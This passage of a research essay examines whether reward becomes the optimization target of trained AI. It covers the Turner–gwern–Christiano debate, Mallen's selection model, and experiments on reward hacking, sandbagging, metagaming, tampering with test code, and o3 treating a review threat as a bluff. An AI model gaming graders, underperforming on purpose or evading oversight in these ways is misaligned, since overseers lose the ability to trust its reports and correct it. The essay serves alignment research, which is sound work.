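gwern's main complaint was about scope. He thought that Turner's claim applied only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, which includes neither people nor today's language models, and that readers came away with a much broader belief. Turner's 2023 note, which limits the essay to model-free policy gradients, concedes some of this. Byrnes would have limited the claim almost the other way round, to a class of model-based algorithms that includes human learning. Christiano had warned that if the claim didn't apply to the methods engineers use, many of its implications for safety would need another look.

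gwern then argued that the note did not rescue the essay, because a model-free algorithm can produce a network that does its own learning. He imagined a machine with two levers, only one of which pays. An engineer trains a simple network, which has no inputs, with the plain policy gradient method, and it learns to pull the left lever. The engineer stops the training and swaps the levers. The network keeps pulling left, since all it ever learned was an action. Turner's description fits this network perfectly.

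The engineer next trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, in the same way, with many swaps during training and a record of past rewards as input. When the levers change this time, the network pulls the wrong one about five times and then switches, without any change to its weights. According to gwern, it has learned to infer whether a swap has happened. For example, if the good lever pays 80% of the time, the bad one never pays, and the prior odds of a swap are 1 to 1,000, each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by five. After four failures the odds are about 0.6 to 1, and after the fifth they are about 3 to 1, so the other lever becomes the better choice.

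This refutes the inference from "the training algorithm doesn't plan for reward" to "the trained network doesn't either". But it doesn't quite produce a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the network's only task is to get reward, so it never has to choose between the task and the reward. A network trained on many games, each with a task distinct from getting reward, would be a better test.

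gwern himself concluded that there is no hard and fast distinction. A model-free algorithm may learn something that optimizes reward, a model-based one may learn something that doesn't, and the result depends on the data, the computing power and how far training has gone. Elsewhere he was much less cautious. He wrote that for humans and language models reward simply *is* the optimization target, and that this explains Claude's reward hacking. The lever example shows that training can have this result, but he needed other evidence to say that it does in a particular language model. Reward hacking alone isn't enough, because a model can learn a trick that scores well without caring about the score.

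gwern also disagreed with Turner about AlphaZero, which Turner doesn't count as optimizing reward because it relies on learned value estimates. gwern pointed out that Go and chess programs of this type give up pieces or territory when they are ahead in order to make victory safer. Their search counts only who wins, so a move with a 90% chance of winning by one point beats a move with an 80% chance of winning by thirty. He regarded the neural network as a cache that saves the search some work, and argued that with enough search its errors would wash out.

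### The request for proof

gwern's lever example was one answer to the forum user who had asked for proofs or experiments. Another answer cited *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and a program returns the one that a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) scores highest. This procedure does optimize the score. But the program makes the selection, and the language model that wrote the responses may have no interest in it, so the answer concerns a different part of the system from the one Turner made his prediction about.

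A commenter who had researched dopamine and human decisions thought that people do optimize for reward, but badly. On this account, people refuse to enter an imaginary machine that would give them perfect experiences because they vividly imagine abandoning their families and fail to picture the pleasures they would gain. A more rational agent would add up its future rewards more accurately and so pursue them more strictly. The commenter acknowledged that this was a theoretical answer to a user who had asked for an empirical one, and knew of no neuroscience that tested it directly. The theory is also hard to disprove from behaviour, since a defender can always say that someone who sacrifices pleasure for their family found the thought of leaving them unrewarding.

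None of these answers included a general theorem about trained networks. The user still thought the question mattered, because if an agent optimizes its reward function, developers would have to protect that function much more carefully.

### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, published *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a more systematic version of the selection argument. He argues that we should expect AIs to have whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. He described the post as mostly repackaging existing ideas.

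Mallen's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. In his causal diagram, a motivation influences behaviour, behaviour earns reward, and reward gives the motivation more influence over the AI that the company finally deploys. To predict which motivations survive, we trace each one through the diagram and see how much influence it gains.

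Suppose four agents each face ten tests. The first wants the program to work, honestly fails the hardest test, and earns 9 from the tests plus 0.8 from the reward model, for a total of 9.8. The second wants reward and writes a special case that fools the hardest test, for a total of 10.8. The third is a schemer that wants power after deployment, and it does the same because it needs the reward to survive. The fourth wants the program to work but has also picked up a habit of writing special cases for hard tests, so it does the same. Selection favours the last three equally over the first.

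The behavioral selection model therefore supports both Christiano's point that an imperfect reward counts against the intended motivation and Turner's point that this doesn't favour the pursuit of reward in particular. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stressed that motivations producing nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment.

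He later added to these candidates in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), published by Redwood Research. He argued that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously an AI that wants each of its actions to be reinforced, or one that wants companies to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. Both goals are simple and would serve an AI well across many kinds of training, which is also the usual argument for expecting reward-seeking.

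A forum curator said that Mallen's model leaves out an important way AIs might change their own motivations, by reflecting on them, and Mallen agreed. Another reader asked how the model would apply if AIs keep learning after deployment, since selection would then never stop.

By 2026 researchers were also trying to measure reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) count a model as reward-seeking if it represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their definition is broader than Turner's, since a model could meet it even if it never sacrificed the task to get reward.

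### Which claim each critic denies

The same claim can't be both false and already known to everyone, since people can only know what is true. If Christiano is right that training tends to favour agents that pursue reward, then no one in 2019 knew that such agents would fail to appear.

Christiano does not dispute the point Hubinger and van Merwijk called old news, that training doesn't install the reward function as the system's goal. His argument assumes it, because he expects gradient descent to lead to the pursuit of reward by selecting for what scores well, which would be unnecessary if reward were the goal by definition. He disputes the prediction that trained agents won't primarily pursue reward, or at least Turner's confidence in it. gwern denies the same prediction for people and language models, and also denies that limiting it to model-free training makes it safe. Dai made the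 weaker objection that Turner had dismissed a possibility too quickly.

Ngo belongs to both groups because he already understood that reward need not define an agent's motivations, but objected to the stronger conclusions that Turner drew. If a trained system reliably gave up its task for reward, that would be evidence against Turner's prediction, but not against what Hubinger said the field already understood.

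## What experiments on trained models show

By 2025, language models cheated on coding tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. Writing as TurnTrout, he replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* and argued that people use "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour, only one of which his 2022 prediction concerned.

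In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hardcoding the answers that tests expect when asked to write a function. In *reward optimization*, a system tries to raise the score for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible value. Turner traced the confusion between the two to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which defined reward hacking to cover both. He considered almost all the reward hacking observed in language models to be specification gaming. He had made a similar point about reward-hacking results that OpenAI published in 2025, saying that the model was optimizing for things like passing the tests.

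A system might also seek reward as a means to something else, and its written reasoning may not reveal whether it does. Turner gave four possible explanations for a model writing "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a stereotype about AIs from its training text, seeking reward to serve another goal, or valuing reward for itself. Only the last conflicts with his prediction. He added that nobody knows how to reliably test why an AI took an action.

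A commenter argued that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, comes closer to optimizing reward than Turner's division suggests. In the commenter's account, o3 sometimes does strange things that training never rewarded, as long as they fit its sense of "solving the task", which can include tampering with test code. The commenter thought this sense of "the task" was closer to reward than to what the user intended, but did not expect o3 to short-circuit its own reward if it could.

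Another commenter doubted that the distinction matters. The two kinds of system would behave alike, the commenter argued, except in the rare case where a system could overwrite the reward value in the computer's memory, and a deployed system presumably has no such value. Someone replied that the distinction matters a good deal for planning, and not only for how carefully developers protect the reward function. Developers who were confident that their model optimized reward could worry less that it had picked up some unforeseen goal. A deployed system may also have a reward signal if it keeps learning.

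Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before a system knows about reward. Language models know about reward before their reinforcement training begins, so he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then. He still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously, and says he would be proved wrong by a published result showing a system that, in diverse contexts, chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it.

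The last condition is stricter than his 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, which concerns only the choice. A trash robot would meet the 2022 definition if it left the floor dirty because it knew a faulty scorer would give it a score of 1 for doing so. But it would not have touched the scorer, so it might not count against the 2025 prediction.

### The coin and the reward function

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent still ran to the right. This fits Turner's account, but it also fits the view that the agent wanted reward. To predict the agent's behaviour, someone who held that view would first have had to guess what the agent thought produced reward, and "the right-hand end" would have been as good a guess as "the coin".

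Engineers can fix that agent by moving the coin around during training. Højmark and colleagues point out that the same fix may fail if a model has learned to aim at its *grader*, the process that scores its output. A model that correctly anticipates the grader scores as well as one that does what its developers intend, so more varied training doesn't necessarily penalize it.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment on reward tampering, Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude toward modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The two views predict different results here, because a model that wanted reward above all should have taken an easy opportunity to raise it. Turner counts the result as a success for his view. It is good evidence that this model did not optimize reward in his sense, but the reason is unclear. Claude may have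 had no interest in the reward, may rarely have thought of changing it, or may have had some interest that its training against misconduct outweighed.

Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model had used intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. Turner could classify this as specification gaming, and a critic could say that the model was trying to get a high score. Both would expect a model to cheat more if training had rewarded cheating, so the rate alone isn't evidence for one view over the other.

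### Honest answers that taught cheating

The reframing's clearest success is Azarbal's 2025 experiment, in which a model learned to cheat by training on honest solutions. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, each coding problem had several test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by making an exception for the faulty case. Azarbal told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if it had to make such an exception, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With this prompt, the model cheated 28% of the time.

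She took ten solutions to each problem and kept honest ones, which left 146 examples. She also searched them by hand and removed two or three cheats that an automated judge had missed. Training the model on these examples with the prompt that encouraged cheating made it cheat less than before, but training it without that prompt made it cheat more on new problems of the same kind.

A reader who thought of the model as wanting reward would have expected less cheating both times, since training reinforced only honest answers. A reader who accepted the reframing would look at how the model reached those answers. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Training without the prompt taught the model to think this way unasked. The predictions differ, and the result favours the reframing, though Turner admits his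 own forecast was less precise than this.

The effect varied by model. Training on the same examples without the prompt raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. But every model cheated more when trained without the prompt than when trained with it. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o-mini was only passing hidden quirks to a copy of itself.

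A commenter questioned how much this supports Turner's older claim. The model writes out its reasoning, so the training examples include it, and training directly makes such sentences more likely. Turner's 2022 claim was about computations inside the network, and an update could make the same sentences more likely through a different computation. He had conceded this point in his first correction. Another commenter suggested training on the answers alone, which would show whether the written reasoning was responsible. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable.

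The experiment also gives little evidence about whether trained systems value reward. Azarbal fine-tuned the model on selected examples, which resembles giving a reward of 1 to the examples she kept and 0 to the rest, but the model never received a score that it could try to raise. It learned a tendency to think about passing tests, which might be a step toward seeking reward. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* confirms the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and says the effect is "almost certainly not" the reason that leading models cheat today.

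### The same reward under different instructions

Prompt wording also mattered in Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. As Højmark and colleagues summarize it, training that rewards overt hacking can make a model misbehave in situations unlike those it trained on. Developers can partly prevent this with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that such hacking is acceptable, so that the behavior they reward no longer conflicts with their instructions.

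Inoculation is close to the reverse of Azarbal's experiment. She removed permission to cheat from examples of honest work and got more cheating, whereas inoculation adds permission to examples of cheating and reduces the harm. Someone who assumed only that the model wants reward would have no reason to expect the prompt to matter, because the same behaviour earns the same reward under either prompt. On Turner's account, the prompt should matter because what a model learns depends on what led it to act, but this does not by itself predict that permission would make the model behave better.

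Later results complicate this. Højmark and colleagues cite 2026 work by Jan Dubiński and others in which inoculated models could still generalize badly. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on various coding tasks that left room for cheating. Both models learned to cheat and kept cheating on tasks built quite differently from the training tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and both models sought reward more often than they had before this training.

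Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating spread to new tasks, but they did not find the egregious misconduct that Anthropic had. We would expect this pattern from a model whose goal is reward, if other kinds of harm would gain it no reward. But a model that had learned to make tests pass by any means would behave the same way, and Turner's account allows for either. So the spread of cheating counts against a very narrow habit, such as always editing one particular file, but it doesn't show that reward is the goal.

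### Models that reason about their graders

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published the research blog post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* for OpenAI in March 2026. It follows o3 through part of the reinforcement training that built its capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the situation the prompt describes. They found that metagaming became more common during this training, in both capability and alignment tests. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on tests of that kind.

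In one sample, the model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". The model also searched more often for a grader that it assumed existed. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase in metagaming, because metagaming rose steadily in one test while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Successful cheating did not explain it either, because the rate of successful reward hacking that Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed in training remained very low.

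Someone who assumed that the model wants reward would have predicted all of this. A reader of Turner's 2022 essay would not have, because Turner supposed there would be few thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. But his general account of training also predicts these results if the language model had already learned about graders. Thinking about the grader helps the model score well, so training strengthens the habit. The two views disagree about what was in the network before this training, and on that point the results count against the essay.

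In one test, the model seemed to pursue something other than its score. It had to answer questions after learning that too high a score would block its deployment. The released version of o3, which had also had safety training, deliberately did worse in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% at the end of capabilities training. OpenAI thinks the consequences for deployment or for the model's capabilities at least partly motivated this behaviour. A model that aimed only for a high score on the questions would not have deliberately answered some of them wrong. But the model may have guessed that the real grader rewarded something else, and its written reasoning was too confusing to show whether it had.

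Safety training made the model's motives harder to read. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or not to write down its thoughts about the grader. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

Researchers can look inside a network for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. We would expect this result both from a model that values reward and from one that considers what the grader rewards in order to get something else.

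A simpler test gives the model a choice close to Turner's. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the prompt tells the model whether to output an odd or an even number, while a hint implies that the grader rewards the other kind. A late checkpoint of o3 (a copy saved near the end of its capabilities training) followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the prompt said that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff.

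A model that cares about the instruction should ignore the hint, and a model that cares about the score should follow it, so the views make different predictions. The late checkpoint's behaviour supports the idea that it had come to care about the score. But the prompt contains a contradiction, which gives the model a reason to work out what the puzzle is really about. The experimenters say the results partly reflect which interpretation a model leans toward.

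METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents in that summer's Hugging Face incident seemed to act mainly because they wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Both views of reward predict this interest, so it doesn't show what a system wants from the scorer. An AI could study its scorer because it values reward, because it needs a pass to count the job as finished, because it hopes to avoid retraining, or simply because it has learned to do so.

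### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI came closest to separating these motives. They changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too, rather than reading its reasoning.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader prefers code with list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list) and users prefer explicit loops. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. The documents never describe an AI acting on these preferences, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour. Both copies then write programs, and the experimenters compare how often comprehensions appear:

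$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here *p* is the share of programs containing comprehensions among those written by the copy that believes the grader prefers comprehensions, and *q* is the same share for the other copy. Comparing log odds, instead of subtracting *q* from *p*, keeps the measure sensitive when a feature is very common or very rare. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference.

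The experimenters did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might then recognize a test. One model did, and decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. The experimenters included an opposing party because an earlier version, which changed beliefs about only one party, failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership had learned that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it used comprehensions.

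To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please the user slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

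They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from its capabilities training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, though the increase was clear on some sets and doubtful on others. When the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another, the results changed comparatively little between checkpoints, so the late checkpoint had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

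In a more serious version, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can't finish its coding task without that tool. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the gap is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one. A test about falsifying records showed the same pattern.

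A model that valued its task, or just had fixed habits, should have behaved much the same under both beliefs. Someone who assumed the model wants reward would have predicted that it would follow the grader, and the late checkpoint did. This is the strongest evidence so far against Turner's prediction about trained systems. It doesn't contradict his description of training, since updates can strengthen a habit of consulting the grader as they can anything else.

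The 9% figure may be more revealing than the 87%, because a model that breaks a promise in order to finish its work could be devoted to the work. But when the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the work finished, it usually kept its promise and left the task undone, which is close to choosing reward without the task. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which probably lowered promise-breaking under both beliefs, but that alone would not explain why the two copies differed so much.

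Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On short programming tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points in the ordinary GPT-OSS 120b and 86 points in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary model and 15 in the version trained to cheat. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the larger shifts suggest that the models had acquired some general tendency to follow the grader's preferences.

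It remains uncertain what that interest consists of. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that values the grader's approval and one that needs the approval to protect some other goal. Most of the choices also required the model to give up very little, such as using single quotation marks instead of double ones, so it could let the grader decide them and still care more about its task. Turner's claim allows for such a model because it includes the word "primarily".

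The method also has limits. The evidence of an increase during training comes from one training run in one model family, and mostly from short tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents considerably before the method worked, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model would be hard to interpret. They also did not check broadly whether the documents had changed the models in other ways.

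### Reflexes, pursuit and hidden aims

The forum post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A coding model that exaggerates its success may once have pleased a grader by doing so. If it keeps exaggerating after a user has clearly objected and it has acknowledged the objection, it seems to be following a habit it can't drop rather than pursuing anyone's approval.

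In the comments, one of the researchers behind the belief experiment objected that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The post's author already agreed, and they differed only on how often this happens in ordinary use. The experiment is evidence that the models weren't acting purely on reflex in the situations it covered, because they responded to facts about the grader that they had just learned. It doesn't show that the same models pursue reward in ordinary use, such as when they help someone with a spreadsheet.

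Even a model that pursues reward flexibly could be doing so to serve a hidden aim. When researchers first read o3's reasoning from the end of its capabilities training, a common reaction was that the model just wanted a high score on the task in front of it, which would be less worrying than a long-term plan. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* concludes instead that "we can't tell what it is". A commenter disagreed, arguing that a system with a long-term plan would not take such obvious bait, because doing so would reveal its misalignment and invite correction.

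The experimenter replied that the model had not yet received any safety training, so it had little reason to expect consequences for misbehaving. This amount of cheating would not delay a release in practice either. A system with a long-term aim might also have learned that pursuing reward directly works so well in training that it rarely has to think about the aim. We could then watch it pursue reward thousands of times without learning what aim the reward served.

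### Offering the essay's own choice

An experiment that separates these possibilities would have to make reward conflict with the task, then change what the reward is useful for. In Steiner's gridworld, small agents could either do a task or manipulate buttons. The same idea could be tried on a language model with the method of invented documents.

The experimenters would train a model by ordinary reinforcement learning on many office jobs, without telling it to maximize its score or showing it examples of doing so, and would save a copy from before this training. They would then introduce a new job, filing invoices. One copy of the model would learn from documents that the scorer for this job is faulty and records 1 if the invoices stay where they are and 0 if someone files them. Another copy would learn that the scorer works properly. Both copies would also have the information that the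 user needs the invoices filed, and that the automatic checks will pass and the user will be pleased only if they are. The only possible gain from leaving the invoices unfiled would therefore be the recorded score.

The copy that believes the fault exists faces Turner's choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. The other copy shows how often the model files invoices when nothing discourages it. Because the job is new, the model can't already have a habit of not filing invoices.

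To find out why a model leaves them, the experimenters would also vary what it believes will happen to the score. In the ordinary condition, it believes engineers will use the score to update the model they will deploy. In the second, it believes they will use the score to update a copy they will delete the same day. In the third, it believes they will record the score and never use it.

| What the model values | Score updates the deployed model | Score updates a copy that engineers delete | Nobody uses the score |
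|---|---|---|---|
| The finished job, passing checks or a pleased user | Files the invoices | Files the invoices | Files the invoices |
| Getting deployed with its goals intact, with reward as a means | Leaves them | Has no reason to leave them | Has no reason to leave them |
| Reward, as the number that drives updates | Leaves them | Leaves them | Has no reason to leave them |
| The recorded number itself | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them |

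Suppose that, in the ordinary condition, the copy that believes the scorer is faulty leaves the invoices unfiled in 5% of runs before reward training and 85% afterwards, while the copy with the working scorer files them in 95% of runs both before and after. Training has then produced a model that gives up its task for reward. If the 85% drops to 8% when engineers will delete the updated copy, the model was using reward to influence what happened to it later. If the rate stays near 85% even when nobody will use the score, and this holds over several hundred runs and many other jobs, the model has come to value the score itself.

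The experimenters would have to confirm that each copy believed its documents, for example by asking it to predict its score on unrelated questions about the same job. To meet Turner's stricter criteria, they would add a version in which the model can get a score of 1 only by changing the scorer's record. Turner predicts that no model will do this more than 70% of the time after ordinary training. gwern, who thinks reward is the target for language models, should expect some will.
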